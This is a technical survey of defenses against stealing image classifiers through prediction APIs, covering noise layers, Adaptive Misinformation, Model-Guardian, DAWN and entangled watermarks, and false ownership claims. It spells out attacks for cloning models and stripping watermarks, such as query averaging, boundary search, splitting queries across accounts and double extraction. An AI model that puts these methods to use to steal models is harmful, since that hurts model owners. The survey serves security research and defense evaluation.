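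A thief who takes majorities needs a number of answers per label that is roughly proportional to $1/(1-2q)^2$, where $q$ is the flip probability. At a small $\epsilon$, this expression is about $2/\epsilon$, so halving $\epsilon$ roughly doubles the number of answers needed. Lowering $\epsilon$ from 0.02 to 0.01 raises $q$ only from about 45% to 46.5%, so customers hardly notice the change. The owner can keep making averaging harder with little further loss of accuracy for customers, but those with queries in the zone already get answers close to a coin toss.

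If $q$ is exactly one half, the labels in the zone carry no information, so averaging fails completely. Xian and colleagues analyze this case by imagining a second model that matches the owner's outside the zone and gives the opposite label everywhere inside it. A thief who trains on the API's answers cannot tell which of the two models is real.

Suppose 10% of queries fall in the zone. The API then answers 5% of all queries wrongly. A thief who guesses between the two models gets a clone that is wrong on either none of the queries or 10% of them, which also averages 5%. Under these assumptions, even perfect randomness reduces the owner's accuracy as much as the thief's.

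A thief who knows how the layer works can do better, because the noise shows where the boundary is. In the lender's example, the zone runs from 0.567 to 0.767. Ten slightly different queries always get the same label outside the zone, but inside it, at a flip probability of 46.5%, all ten answers agree only about once in 400 times. The thief can find each edge of the zone by repeatedly halving the range, with ten queries at each step, and the boundary is halfway between the edges. This takes around 200 queries, far fewer than averaging needs at a single income, and it works even if $q$ is exactly one half.

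The journal version includes a variant in which the chance of a false label falls gradually with a query's distance from the boundary, without a sharp edge. This makes it harder to find where the false labels begin, but an attacker can still measure that answers become less reliable toward the boundary.

### False scores for unfamiliar inputs

Adaptive Misinformation, the defense by Kariyappa and Qureshi, combines a test for unfamiliar inputs, a second model that gives wrong answers, and a rule for switching between that model and the original. It uses no random noise, so an attacker gains nothing by averaging answers to repeated queries. It also works with any number of classes.

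The test treats an input as familiar if the classifier's highest confidence score is above a threshold τ. A classifier tends to be more confident about inputs like those it was trained on. On CIFAR-10, benign test images mostly got high top scores, while queries from the Knockoff attack and Jacobian-based augmentation got lower ones.

Classifiers can also be confident about things they have never seen, so the owner trains the model on a set of outliers too. This method, called outlier exposure, adds a second term to the usual training loss:

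$$\mathcal{L}(f(x),y)+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}(f(x'),\mathcal{U}).$$

Here $x$ is an ordinary training example with label $y$, and $x'$ is an outlier. $\mathcal{U}$ gives every class the same score, so the second term trains the model to give all classes similar scores on outliers. For a flower classifier, the researchers used photographs of indoor scenes as outliers, and the attacker later sent photographs from ImageNet.

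The owner trains the second model, $\hat f$, on the original data to give wrong answers. Its loss is $-\log(1-\hat f_y(x))$, where $\hat f_y(x)$ is the score it gives the true class, so training pushes that score toward zero. For a picture of a fox, a fox score of 0.70 gives a loss of 1.20, while a fox score of 0.05 gives a loss of only 0.05.

The API publishes a mixture of the two models' scores:

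$$y'=(1-\alpha)f(x)+\alpha\hat f(x), \qquad \alpha=\frac{1}{1+\exp(\nu(y_{\max}-\tau))}.$$

In this formula, $y_{\max}$ is the top score from the true model and $\nu$ controls how abruptly the answer changes. Kariyappa and Qureshi set $\nu$ to 1,000, which makes the mixture close to a switch. With a threshold of 0.90, the weights are:

| Top score | Weight on the true model | Weight on the wrong model |
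|---|---|---|
| 0.910 | over 99.99% | under 0.01% |
| 0.905 | 99.3% | 0.7% |
| 0.901 | 73.1% | 26.9% |
| 0.899 | 26.9% | 73.1% |
| 0.895 | 0.7% | 99.3% |

Suppose the wrong model gives a garden-camera picture the scores fox 0.01, dog 0.09, cat 0.90. If the true scores are fox 0.905, dog 0.070, cat 0.025, the API publishes fox 0.899, dog 0.070, cat 0.031. If the true scores are fox 0.895, dog 0.080, cat 0.025, it publishes fox 0.016, dog 0.090, cat 0.894. A drop of 0.01 in the true fox score changes the published top label from fox to cat, with about the same confidence.

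The owner raises τ to give more queries false answers and lowers it to protect more honest clients. (The paper states this the wrong way round in one passage, but the formula is clear.)

In a two-class model, a low top score means that the input is near the boundary, so Adaptive Misinformation would target much the same queries as Zheng's layer, with far less computation. But false answers are easier to correct when there are only two classes. If the model that produces them is reliably wrong, a thief who can tell which answers come from it only has to swap the labels. Kariyappa and Qureshi tested only classifiers with at least ten classes.

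### Results on images

Kariyappa and Qureshi tested the defense on images of digits, clothing and 17 kinds of flower, and on the CIFAR-10 dataset. They report that it lowered the clone's accuracy by up to 40% and the accuracy of the owner's model by less than 0.5%.

A stricter setting produced the flower clone that reached only 14.3% accuracy, compared with 63.6% under MAD. Random guessing among 17 flowers would score about 6%, so that clone was close to useless. The setting also raised the error rate of the owner's classifier from 1.8% to almost 9%.

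Adaptive Misinformation replaces the true scores almost entirely, while MAD's false scores stay correlated with them. On digits, with both defenses set to give the owner 92% accuracy, Adaptive Misinformation's published scores were farther from the true ones than MAD's.

Training on labels alone did not help the Knockoff attacker, because Adaptive Misinformation changes the labels as well as the scores. The results against Jacobian-based augmentation were less clear. That attack produced worse clones even without a defense, and the attacker sometimes did better with labels than with scores. In those cases, Adaptive Misinformation did about as well as MAD or slightly better.

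### Keeping only the confident answers

A thief who knows the defense can try to tell which model produced an answer. The defense returns a true answer only when its top score is above τ, so the thief can discard every answer with a lower top score. This works if the model that produces the false answers often gives top scores below τ.

Kariyappa and Qureshi reply that the owner can make the two models look alike by flattening the true model's scores or sharpening the wrong model's. Sharpening seems the better choice, because flattening would distort honest clients' scores, and leaving those scores intact is one of the defense's main advantages over MAD.

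The researchers also argue that discarding answers is expensive, since most of the thief's queries produce nothing useful. If 5% of a thief's photographs passed the test, collecting 50,000 true answers would take a million queries. That would have cost $500 at Google's 2016 minimum price, which a company could afford. The volume might be a greater risk for the thief, because the owner could block a client who sends so many unfamiliar inputs, as the researchers suggest. But blocking clients has the same problems as detectors, including attackers who use many accounts.

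### Thieves with realistic images

Like the filter in *Extraction of Complex DNN Models*, Adaptive Misinformation offers little protection against an attacker whose images resemble the model owner's. Kariyappa and Qureshi limit their claims to attackers without such data. In response to the threat of adaptive attacks, they point out that these attackers have no reliable way to generate inputs that resemble the owner's data.

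Later attackers generated useful inputs with a second network that learns from the API's answers. *Model-Guardian* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested several such attacks on CIFAR-10, including DFMS, by Sanyal's group, with up to 20 million queries each. MAZE, DFME and DisGUIDE also generate their own images.

| | No defense | Adaptive Misinformation | Model-Guardian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's accuracy | 95.5% | 94.6% | 95.5% |
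| Clone accuracy, MAZE | 45.6% | 43.0% | 11.3% |
| Clone accuracy, DFME | 88.1% | 82.0% | 11.8% |
| Clone accuracy, DFMS | 91.2% | 85.8% | 13.0% |
| Clone accuracy, DisGUIDE | 94.0% | 88.2% | 14.9% |

Adaptive Misinformation lowered the strongest clones' accuracy by only about six points. The generated images probably often get high top scores, so the API answers them truthfully. Yang's group was promoting its own defense, and a higher threshold might have stopped more queries but hurt the owner more. Still, the six-point drop is far from the flower clone's near-total failure.

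### Honest clients with unusual inputs

Honest clients also send pictures that confuse the model. If a badger walks past the garden camera, the classifier has no correct label for it, but scores of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 would show the client that the model is unsure. With Adaptive Misinformation, the API might instead report a cat with a score of 0.90. A client who has a person review uncertain pictures would file this one as a cat without review.

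The same can happen with a blurry image of a fox. The classifier correctly identifies the fox, but its top score of 0.70 is below the threshold, so the client receives a wrong answer. Returning only the label "fox" or refusing to answer would be much less harmful.

Kariyappa and Qureshi have no adequate answer to this objection. Their defense treats the sender of an unfamiliar input as malicious, but they measure accuracy on test images from the same dataset as the training images. Their figures therefore cover unclear images of familiar subjects but not images of unfamiliar ones. False answers would do the most harm in fields where unusual inputs matter most, such as medicine, where a doctor may send a scan because it looks strange.

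### What Model-Guardian kept

Model-Guardian keeps the idea of judging each query and altering only the suspicious answers, but it looks for artificial images, whatever they show. Its three detectors were trained to recognize images from data-free attacks and from two common kinds of image generator. They examine gradients from a pretrained network, which suppress the image's content and bring out traces left by the generator. Model-Guardian treats a query as malicious if any detector flags it.

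It also gives up on wrong labels. For a flagged query, it adds the same number $r$ to every score and rescales them to sum to 1:

$$p_i''=\frac{p_i+r}{\sum_k (p_k+r)}.$$

With $r=1$, scores of fox 0.70, dog 0.25 and cat 0.05 become 0.425, 0.3125 and 0.2625. The order stays the same, so an honest client whose picture is flagged by mistake still gets the right label, but so does a thief. Anyone who knows $r$ can recover the original scores exactly, here by multiplying each new score by 4 and subtracting 1.

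The altered scores are therefore a weak obstacle, and much of the protection shown in the table probably comes from another rule. Once a client has sent 50,000 queries, Model-Guardian cuts off service if it has flagged more than half of them. An attack that needs 20 million queries would stop after 0.25% of them. An attacker could get around the rule by sending 50,000 queries from each of 400 accounts, or by mixing in enough real photographs to keep the flagged share below half.

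Model-Guardian's detectors are also not designed to flag real photographs. A Knockoff attacker sends only those, so Model-Guardian offers little protection against the attack that Adaptive Misinformation handled best.

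## Marking the API's answers so that a stolen copy can be identified

An owner who cannot prevent a theft may still be able to prove it afterwards. The usual way is to watermark the classifier by making it give deliberately wrong answers to a secret set of inputs, called the trigger set. If a competitor's model makes the same mistakes on those inputs, it is probably a copy.

Owners can train a watermark into a model by adding a trigger set of wrongly labeled inputs to the training data. Anyone who copies the model's file also copies the watermark, but a thief who works through a prediction API never gets the file.

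### Why a trained-in mark disappears

Jia, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2020), in *Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction*, show how the mark gets lost with a network small enough to check by hand. It takes two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, which normally lie between 0 and 1, and should answer "yes" if they add up to more than 1. As a watermark, it also answers "yes" whenever $x_2=-1$, which never happens in ordinary use. The owner's network answers "yes" if this sum is positive:

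$$R(x_1)+2R(x_2)-R(x_2+2)+1.$$

Here $R(z)$ equals $z$ if $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise. For ordinary inputs, the sum is $x_1+x_2-1$, as intended. For $x_2=-1$, it is $x_1$, so the answer is "yes" and the mark works.

The thief sends ordinary inputs and trains a clone on the answers. The clone's sum is $0.96R(x_1)+1.08R(x_2)-1$, which is nearly right for ordinary inputs. For $x_2=-1$ the sum is at most −0.04, so the clone answers "no". The thief never sent an input with $x_2=-1$, so the answers did not contain the mark.

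Larger networks have the same problem. In a digit classifier with 32 hidden units, watermarked images activated different units than ordinary digits did, and fewer of them. In another test on digits, the owner's model gave the planted answer for nearly all the watermarked images, but a clone did so for only 0.3% of them.

### How DAWN chooses its wrong answers

*DAWN* (Szyller, Marchal and colleagues, 2019; conference version 2021) avoids this problem by marking the API's answers instead of the owner's model. The name stands for "Dynamic Adversarial Watermarking of Neural Networks". The API gives every client a small share of wrong answers, and a thief who trains on them builds the watermark into the clone. Unlike the watermark that gradient redirection can plant, this one requires no gradient calculations.

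A keyed hash decides which answers are wrong. This is a function that turns an input and a secret key into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same input and key. DAWN's hash has 256 bits, and the first 128 decide whether to falsify the answer:

$$\text{answer wrongly if}\quad \mathrm{HMAC}(K,x)_{[0,127]} < r\times 2^{128}.$$

Here $K$ is the owner's key, $x$ is the input and $r$ is the share of answers to falsify. If $r$ is 0.5%, the API falsifies an answer only when the first half of the hash, read as a fraction between 0 and 1, is below 0.005. For example, a picture whose fraction is 0.0031 gets a wrong answer.

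The other 128 bits determine how DAWN shuffles the highest scores. If the garden camera's true scores are fox 0.70, dog 0.25 and cat 0.05, the API might return fox 0.25, dog 0.05 and cat 0.70. This looks like a normal answer, but the top label is now cat. The shuffle has to change the top label, because every label in the trigger set must differ from the one the owner's model actually gave.

The API gives the same answer to the same picture, whichever client sends it. If it answers 0.5% of queries wrongly, a client who sends 50,000 queries gets about 250 wrong answers, give or take 16. Those pictures and their false labels are the client's trigger set. Different clients send different pictures, so a trigger set that matches a stolen copy also shows which account the thief used.

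The clone learns the false labels because large networks can memorize arbitrary exceptions. Szyller and colleagues also tried to find the false labels with a method that groups training examples by the activity they cause inside the clone. On average, it found only 67 of the 250 false labels and also discarded about a quarter of the correct ones.

### Proving ownership to a judge

Before any dispute arises, the owner has to use a public, time-stamped board to publish a hash of the model and a hash of each client's trigger set with its false labels. The hashes do not reveal the model or the trigger sets, but anyone who later receives these can check them against the hashes to confirm that the owner has not changed them.

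When a suspicious model appears, the owner confidentially gives a trusted judge the original model and the client's trigger set. The judge confirms that both match the published hashes and that the owner registered the model first. The judge also runs the owner's model on the trigger set to check that its true labels differ from the false ones. The judge then sends the trigger set to the suspect's API and counts how often it returns the false label. The accused can win by producing their own model and showing that it was registered before the owner's.

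In their main tests, the researchers required a match on at least half the trigger set. To find the chance that an innocent model would pass, they assume that it matches each false label with probability $1/m$, where $m$ is the number of classes. For a trigger set of size $|T|$ and a tolerated error rate $e$, the chance is

$$P=\sum_{i=0}^{\lfloor e|T|\rfloor}\binom{|T|}{i}\left(\frac{m-1}{m}\right)^{i}\left(\frac{1}{m}\right)^{|T|-i}.$$

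Each term is the probability of exactly $i$ mismatches. With ten classes and ten trigger pictures, an innocent model would match five or more about once in 600 tries. With 250 trigger pictures, it would match 25 on average, and its chance of matching 125 or more is about $2\times10^{-57}$.

An owner with many clients has many trigger sets to try, and each one adds another chance of a false match. Szyller and colleagues planned for a million clients and wanted the overall chance of a false match to be below $2^{-64}$, or about one in 18 billion billion. That requires a chance below $5.4\times10^{-26}$ for each trigger set, which takes 109 wrong answers for a model with 10 classes, 47 for one with 43 classes and 27 for one with 256 classes.

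The owner then divides this number by the fewest queries that a thief would need, which gives the rate of wrong answers.

### Results against two kinds of extraction

The researchers tested DAWN on three small networks, using the attacks Juuti's group had developed, and on three large ones, using the Knockoff attack. The second column gives the calculated number of wrong answers for each attack, and the last gives the share of these that the clone repeated.

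| Owner's classifier | Wrong answers needed | Queries | Clone accuracy, no DAWN | Clone accuracy, DAWN | False labels repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, small network | 109 (0.43%) | 25,600 | 95.0% | 78.9% | 100% |
| Traffic signs, small network | 47 (0.18%) | 25,520 | 61.0% | 61.4% | 98% |
| CIFAR-10, small network | 109 (0.07%) | 160,000 | 60.0% | 61.0% | 71% |
| Traffic signs, large network | 47 (0.05%) | 100,000 | 97.4% | 97.7% | 100% |
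| CIFAR-10, large network | 109 (0.11%) | 100,000 | 88.3% | 88.4% | 100% |
| Everyday objects, large network | 27 (0.03%) | 100,000 | 72.7% | 72.0% | 94% |

All six clones repeated more than half the false labels, so the owner could prove the theft with confidence above $1-2^{-64}$. Elsewhere the paper gives 73% for the large traffic-sign clone, which is also above half. The accuracy of the owner's API fell by only 0.03 to 0.5 percentage points. DAWN is not designed to make clones less accurate, and only the digit clone lost much accuracy.

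### Washing the mark out

A thief can train the clone in ways that discourage memorizing, such as dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. Szyller and colleagues tested dropout against a mark made of 250 false labels, with a thief who had all the owner's training images. A small CIFAR-10 clone trained normally reached 79% accuracy and repeated 92% of the false labels. With dropout, it reached 77% accuracy and repeated 25% of them. Dropout did not remove the mark from larger clones trained on traffic signs or CIFAR-10.

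The researchers argue that the owner could still win the CIFAR-10 case by requiring only a 20% match. The formula does not support this if the API has many clients. An innocent ten-class model has about a 1 in 600,000 chance of matching 50 or more of 250 false labels. If a million clients each had a trigger set of that size, the model would reach the 20% threshold on one or two of the sets by chance.

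A more effective way to remove the mark is to steal the model twice. The thief builds a clone, labels a new set of photographs with it, and trains a second clone on those labels. The thief controls the first clone, so it doesn't add new false labels, and the new photographs are not in the trigger set. With the three large networks, the second clones repeated only 10% to 18% of the false labels and were 0.4 to 3.6 percentage points less accurate than the first. Fine-tuning the first clone on new photographs worked about as well.

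Szyller and colleagues concede that DAWN cannot protect a model against a thief with unlimited natural images. It protects better when the thief has few images. A thief with only a few real images of digits got a first clone with 71% accuracy and a second with 49%.

They also tested pruning, which sets some of the clone's weights to zero, and concluded that it removes the mark only by making the clone useless. But in one of their own tests, pruning half the weights of the large traffic-sign clone lowered its accuracy by only 0.3 points, while the share of false labels it repeated fell from 73% to 33%, below the required half.

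The 50% threshold was too high in this case. With 43 classes, a model that was not stolen would match a third of about 50 false labels only once in $10^{15}$ tries. A judge who had set a lower threshold beforehand could still have identified the clone.

The same applies to a thief who throws answers away at random. Someone can buy 125,000 answers for $62.50 at Google's 2016 minimum price, discard 60% of them, and keep the 50,000 needed for training. The clone will have seen only about 250 of the 625 false labels, so it will match fewer than half of them. The researchers dismiss this attack as unrealistic because it takes more data and queries, but a thief with plenty of photographs can do it cheaply. A better reason to dismiss it is that, with ten classes, 250 matches out of 625 are still overwhelming evidence of copying.

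### Where DAWN's assumptions fail

DAWN works only against thieves who offer the clone to others through an API. If a company uses a clone privately, for instance to sort its own photographs, the owner of the original model cannot test it.

The watermark also depends on the thief trusting the API's answers. A tiny change to a picture gives it an unrelated hash, so a thief could send three near-copies of each picture and keep the majority label. If the API answered 0.5% of queries wrongly, only about 4 pictures in 50,000 would get two or more wrong answers. The thief would pay $75 instead of $25 and remove almost the entire watermark.

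To prevent this, the owner can hash a rough summary of the picture instead of the picture itself. DAWN takes the numbers from a middle layer of the owner's network and records only whether each is above or below its usual value. Near-copies mostly share the same summary, so they get the same treatment. Szyller and colleagues tested this only on digits, sending ten slightly altered versions of each image. With small alterations, more than 85% of the wrong answers stayed consistent. They turned this protection off in their main experiments.

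Lukas, Jiang and colleagues (2021) tried larger alterations in *SoK*, a comparison of 11 watermarking methods. One of their attacks sends randomly cropped or flipped versions of each image and trains the clone on the average of the API's answers. It was the only attack they tried that removed DAWN's mark on CIFAR-10.

Splitting the queries over several accounts does not change which answers are wrong, but it leaves each account with a smaller trigger set. The owner can compensate by raising the rate of wrong answers. For the classifier of everyday objects, Szyller and colleagues calculate that the owner could identify 35 colluding accounts while losing less than one point of accuracy. Raising the rate does not work against hundreds of accounts. If 500 accounts sent 100 queries each to a ten-class API, none could receive the 109 wrong answers that the paper's standard requires. They suggest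 verifying phone numbers or credit cards and looking for linked accounts, which brings back the difficulties of detection.

A thief who needs few queries is also hard to catch. On CIFAR-10, Lukas and colleagues used about 5,000 images to build clones within five percentage points of the owner's accuracy, starting from a network already trained on other images. At the rate DAWN chose for its large CIFAR-10 model, 5,000 queries produce about five wrong answers. Even at a rate of 0.5%, they produce 25. A model that was not stolen would match all 25 with probability $10^{-25}$, which is slightly too high to meet DAWN's standard for a million clients.

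Honest clients get deliberately wrong answers at the same rate. At 0.5%, a clinic that sends 10,000 scans a year would receive about 50 false results. These would look like ordinary answers, and resending a scan would return the same mistake. In *DynaMarks*, Chakraborty, Xing and colleagues (2022) call this unacceptable for uses such as malware detection and cancer diagnosis. The rate can be much lower for models with many classes, about one answer in 3,700 for a model that classifies everyday objects, but a doctor would not accept deliberate errors even at that rate.

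DynaMarks marks the probability scores that the API returns. It moves some probability from the top class to another class, following a secret pattern, and the owner later looks for that pattern in the scores of a suspected copy. The method is meant to preserve the accuracy of the owner's model. But when the top label stays the same, a thief who trains only on labels doesn't receive the mark.

### Entangling the mark with the task

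Jia and colleagues returned to marks that the owner trains into the model, but changed the training so that clones would carry the mark too. They trained the network to recognize marked and ordinary pictures by the same features. A clone that learned those features from ordinary pictures would also respond to the mark.

The owner takes pictures from one class, such as the digit 1, adds a small pattern such as a white square, and labels them as a different class, such as 9. The pattern must not make the picture look like the new class. (A horizontal line near the top of a 1 would turn it into something like a 7, and innocent models would then give the planted answer.)

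Normal training would put the marked pictures in a cluster of their own inside the network, far from the real 9s. To bring the two groups together, the researchers use a measure called the soft nearest neighbor loss:

$$S=-\frac1N\sum_{i}\ln\frac{\sum_{j\neq i,\;g_j=g_i}e^{-\|h_i-h_j\|^2/\tau}}{\sum_{k\neq i}e^{-\|h_i-h_k\|^2/\tau}}.$$

Here $h_i$ is the network's internal representation of picture $i$, $g_i$ indicates whether the picture is marked or a real 9, and $\tau$ controls how much distant pictures count. The fraction is close to 1 if all of a picture's neighbors belong to its group.

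Suppose there are two marked pictures and two real 9s, each represented by a single number, and $\tau=1$. If the marked pictures both sit at 0 and the 9s at 3, $S$ is about 0.0002. If all four sit at the same point, each fraction is 1/3 and $S$ is 1.10. A higher $S$ therefore means that the groups are more entangled, so training rewards it:

$$\text{total loss}=\text{cross-entropy}-\kappa\sum_{\text{layers}}S.$$

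The owner chooses $\kappa$ to balance the strength of the mark against accuracy on the real task. Training uses only the cross-entropy on batches of ordinary data. Every so often, it inserts a batch of marked pictures and real examples of the target class, and applies the full formula to that batch.

### What survives in the clone

The researchers tested a thief who had the owner's training inputs without their labels, knew the network's design, and trained a clone on the API's answers. The last two columns show how much more often the clone gave the planted answer to marked inputs than an unmarked model did.

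| Task | Owner's accuracy, ordinary mark | Owner's accuracy, entangled mark | Ordinary mark in clone | Entangled mark in clone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 99.0% | 98.9% | 0.3% | 65.7% |
| Clothing (FashionMNIST) | 90.5% | 90.3% | 9.0% | 58.1% |
| Spoken commands | 98.1% | 97.5% | 3.6% | 41.7% |
| Clothing, deeper network | 91.6% | 88.3% | 5.7% | 24.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.8% | 85.4% | 7.8% | 18.7% |
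| CIFAR-100 | 54.1% | 53.9% | 8.3% | 21.6% |

Entangling helped a great deal on the first three tasks. The evidence for CIFAR-10 is weak, because the results varied more between runs than between the two kinds of mark. Even the owner's CIFAR-10 model gave the planted answer only 26% of the time. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that the method gets harder to use with deeper networks and more complex tasks.

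"Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction" reports that an owner can identify a model as a stolen copy with 95% confidence after sending it fewer than 100 queries. This standard is far lower than DAWN's, since an owner who tested 100 innocent models would wrongly accuse about five of them. But the owner can raise the confidence by sending more queries, because the pattern works on any number of pictures, while DAWN's trigger set contains only what the client sent.

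Entangled marks also avoid several of DAWN's weaknesses. The API returns its model's real answers, so neither taking a majority over near-copies nor splitting queries across accounts removes the mark. A stolen model file contains the mark too. But the owner cannot tell from the mark which client was the thief, and marking reduced the accuracy of the owner's model by 0.81 points on average, more than DAWN did in any test. Training took about 1.5 to 2 times as much computation, and Chakraborty and colleagues warn that poorly chosen settings severely damage the model's accuracy.

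### Attacks on entangled marks

The mark depends on keeping the pattern and the two classes secret. Jia and colleagues tested a thief who knew everything except the classes. The thief guessed a pair and trained the clone to separate the marked pictures from real ones. On pictures of clothing, a wrong guess lowered the mark's success from 49% to 23%, which was still enough to prove ownership. A correct guess lowered it to 6%. With ten classes there are 90 ordered pairs to try, and they argue that training a clone for each would defeat the purpose of stealing.

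A thief can also run the clone behind a filter that gives random answers to unusual inputs. One such filter caught 99.9% of the marked clothing pictures but lowered the clone's accuracy by seven percentage points. Jia and colleagues count that loss as a success for the defense, but a thief who only wanted a cheap service might accept it.

Lukas and colleagues found that entangled marks survived when the thief trained a clone from scratch, but not when the thief started from a network already trained on other pictures. Such a network already has features for recognizing objects, so it probably depends less on copying the owner's entangled ones. Knockoff attackers normally start this way, so the mark fails against one of the most practical forms of theft.

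In a comparison of 11 methods, none survived every attack. An attack counted as removing the mark only if the clone's accuracy stayed within five points of the original model's. *Customized Watermarking for Deep Neural Networks via Label Distribution Perturbation* (2022) tested several methods on CIFAR-10. DAWN's mark survived when a new network was trained on the marked model's outputs, while most other marks disappeared, but fine-tuning weakened it.

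### Framing an innocent model

A watermark can also support a false accusation. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) showed how a dishonest owner could claim ownership of models that no one had stolen. The accuser slightly alters pictures until many different models misclassify them in the same way, then registers them as a trigger set. Models trained later by other people tend to make the same mistakes because adversarial examples often transfer between models.

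DAWN's time stamps do not prevent this, since the accuser registers the pictures before the innocent model exists. The hash does not prevent it either, because the accuser calculates the false label that DAWN would assign to a picture, alters the picture until other models give that label, and pretends that a client sent it. The judge also checks that the owner's own model disagrees with the false labels, but the accuser can pass this check by retraining that model to answer the altered pictures correctly.

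Liu and colleagues used 100 altered pictures per claim and compared two standards of proof. The strict bar is the lowest match among clones that the judge has built, and the middle bar is the average match over such clones and independent models. The innocent models in the table differed from the accuser's in design and training data, though this is only presumed for Amazon's commercial face-analysis service.

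| Innocent model | False labels matched | Middle bar, DAWN | Strict bar, DAWN | Strict bar, entangled marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 69.3% | 38.5% | 76.0% | 64.0% |
| Ten ImageNet classes | 87.6% | 42.5% | 82.0% | 63.0% |
| Amazon Rekognition | 68.0% | 26.0% | 45.0% | 2.0% |

Every false claim passed the middle bar. The CIFAR-10 claim failed DAWN's strict bar, although the paper's text suggests that it passed. It did pass when the innocent model had the same design or training data as the accuser's model.

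The Amazon result is less alarming than it looks, because the task had only two classes. By Szyller and colleagues' formula, a model would match 68 or more of 100 labels by chance about once in 5,000 tries. That falls far short of their standard, so a judge who applied it would reject the claim. The formula gives no such protection with ten classes. It measures only the chance of accidental matches, so 69 deliberate matches out of 100 would look conclusive.

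The attack also takes little computing time. For CIFAR-10, the accuser trained ten extra models at 18 minutes each on one graphics processor, then spent 14 minutes altering the pictures. An accuser whose model was only 75% accurate could still pass the middle threshold when accusing a model that was 86% accurate. But the accuser needed data similar to the innocent model's training data, so models trained on rare or private data may be harder to claim falsely.

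Some owners identify a model by how it already behaves on chosen inputs, without planting a mark, which is called fingerprinting. *FIT-Print* (2025) reports that existing fingerprinting methods are also vulnerable to false claims of ownership, and proposes a new kind of fingerprint designed to resist them.

Judges could test each trigger set on their own independent models, and dismiss the claim if it would also identify those models as stolen. Liu and colleagues consider this more effective than asking the accuser to prove that the trigger set is genuine, but it takes the judge time and computing power. Under DAWN, clients could also sign their queries so that the owner cannot alter them later. A dishonest owner could get around this by having an accomplice sign up as a client and send the altered pictures.

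## Testing a defense against an attacker who knows it

Many of these defenses did well against the attacks their designers tried but much worse against modified attacks. Anyone judging a new defense can make the same modifications. The six tests below cover most of the failures so far, ordered roughly from easiest to hardest for an attacker.

For comparison, the tester needs the accuracy of a clone copied from the undefended service and the accuracy of the defended service itself. The tester should also tune each attack as carefully as a real thief would.

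### Six tests

The tester first discards the scores and trains a clone on the top labels alone. If this clone is as good as one built from an API that returns only true labels, the false scores protect the model no better than withholding the scores would. This was the result for reverse sigmoid and the label-preserving version of MAD. If the clone is worse, the API must be returning wrong labels, and the tester should measure how many of them go to honest clients.

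The next test uses realistic queries, meaning inputs of the kind the model was built for but from another source. If a detector does not flag them, or the API returns unaltered predictions, the defense works only against attackers with unsuitable data. PRADA failed this test when queried with ordinary photographs. *MISLEADER* (2025) describes the assumption that attackers send unfamiliar inputs as a major limitation shared by existing defenses. *Attackers Can Do Better* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2025) reports that only 18% of 44 papers on stealing image classifiers had tried images from the same field as the owner's.

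The tester then repeats each query several times, sends slightly altered copies of it, and averages the answers. If exact repeats get different answers, averaging removes the noise. If only the altered copies get different answers, storing past answers is not enough to stop averaging. The boundary layer had this weakness. Altered copies also removed DAWN's watermark.

Averaging helps even against an API that returns only true labels. Tang and colleagues sent three randomly cropped or flipped copies of each photograph. If two copies are labeled as one sparrow and the third as another, the attacker can use those votes as a crude set of scores. The clone of the bird classifier improved from 49.1% to 53.3%, and the clone of the CIFAR-100 classifier from 55.5% to 61.2%. The attack used three times as many queries, and using the extra queries to label more photographs might also have produced some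 of this gain.

In the fourth test, the tester divides the queries among many accounts. A defense that treats every query alike passes automatically. For defenses that track each client, such as PRADA and the extraction monitor, the useful result is how many accounts an attacker needs.

A larger budget shows whether the defense stops the theft or only raises its price. If the clone's accuracy keeps climbing toward the undefended level, the thief just has to pay more, as with APIs that withhold their scores. Results at a single budget can hide this. The figures here are invented:

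| Queries | Clone accuracy, no defense | Defense A | Defense B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 80% | 50% | 68% |
| 20,000 | 83% | 80% | 71% |
| 500,000 | 88% | 87% | 80% |

A thief who wants a clone with 80% accuracy needs 10,000 queries with no defense, 20,000 against defense A and 500,000 against defense B. At Google's 2016 minimum price, those queries cost $5, $10 and $250, so defense A costs the thief only an extra $5. A paper that reported only the first row would make defense A look stronger, because in that row A lowers the clone's accuracy by 30 points and B by only 12. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025) lists the number of queries needed to match an earlier attack among the figures papers can use to measure efficiency.

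In the last test, the tester knows the whole design except the owner's secret keys and writes a program to turn the published scores back into the original ones. If a clone trained on the restored scores is as good as one trained on the originals, the distortion has only added a step to the theft. Reverse sigmoid and MAD both did badly on this test.

An attacker needs only one method to succeed, so a defense should be judged by the most accurate clone produced in any of the tests.

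### Getting more from each label

Some attacks work against several defenses at once. *Black-Box Dissector* (2021) describes one that uses only labels. It relies on the fact that a photograph can resemble more than one class. In one example, a bird classifier gave an ImageNet picture a score of 0.136 for Anna's hummingbird and 0.117 for common yellowthroat, based on different parts of the image. A label-only API would return "hummingbird". If the attacker covers the part that looks like a hummingbird and sends the picture again, the API may return "yellowthroat", which reveals the runner-up class.

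The attacker can't look inside the API's model to see which part of a picture it relies on, so they use the clone instead. Grad-CAM uses the clone's gradients to calculate which areas of the picture raised the score of the predicted class. The attacker covers a rectangle around such an area with random pixels, tries this several times, and keeps the version that most lowers the clone's score for the original label. They then send the API the altered pictures on which the clone is most confident. If the API's label doesn't change, the clone was probably relying on the wrong area, and training it on both versions of the picture helps correct this.

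The other half of the attack needs no queries. It covers random parts of unlabeled photographs, averages the clone's own scores over the covered copies, and uses the averages as extra training examples for the next clone. This makes the clone less likely to memorize individual labels, including false ones.

With 30,000 queries and no defense, the clone of a CIFAR-10 classifier reached 80.5% accuracy, compared with 74.4% for a label-only Knockoff attack. The researchers then turned on two defenses:

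| Defense on CIFAR-10 | Owner's accuracy | Knockoff clone | Black-Box Dissector clone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.6% | 74.4% | 80.5% |
| Adaptive Misinformation, threshold 0.5 | 91.2% | 74.1% | 80.0% |
| Adaptive Misinformation, threshold 0.7 | 89.1% | 73.6% | 78.3% |
| Adaptive Misinformation, threshold 0.9 | 85.1% | 55.0% | 74.4% |
| Prediction poisoning (MAD), limit 0.5 | 91.6% | 71.8% | 80.0% |
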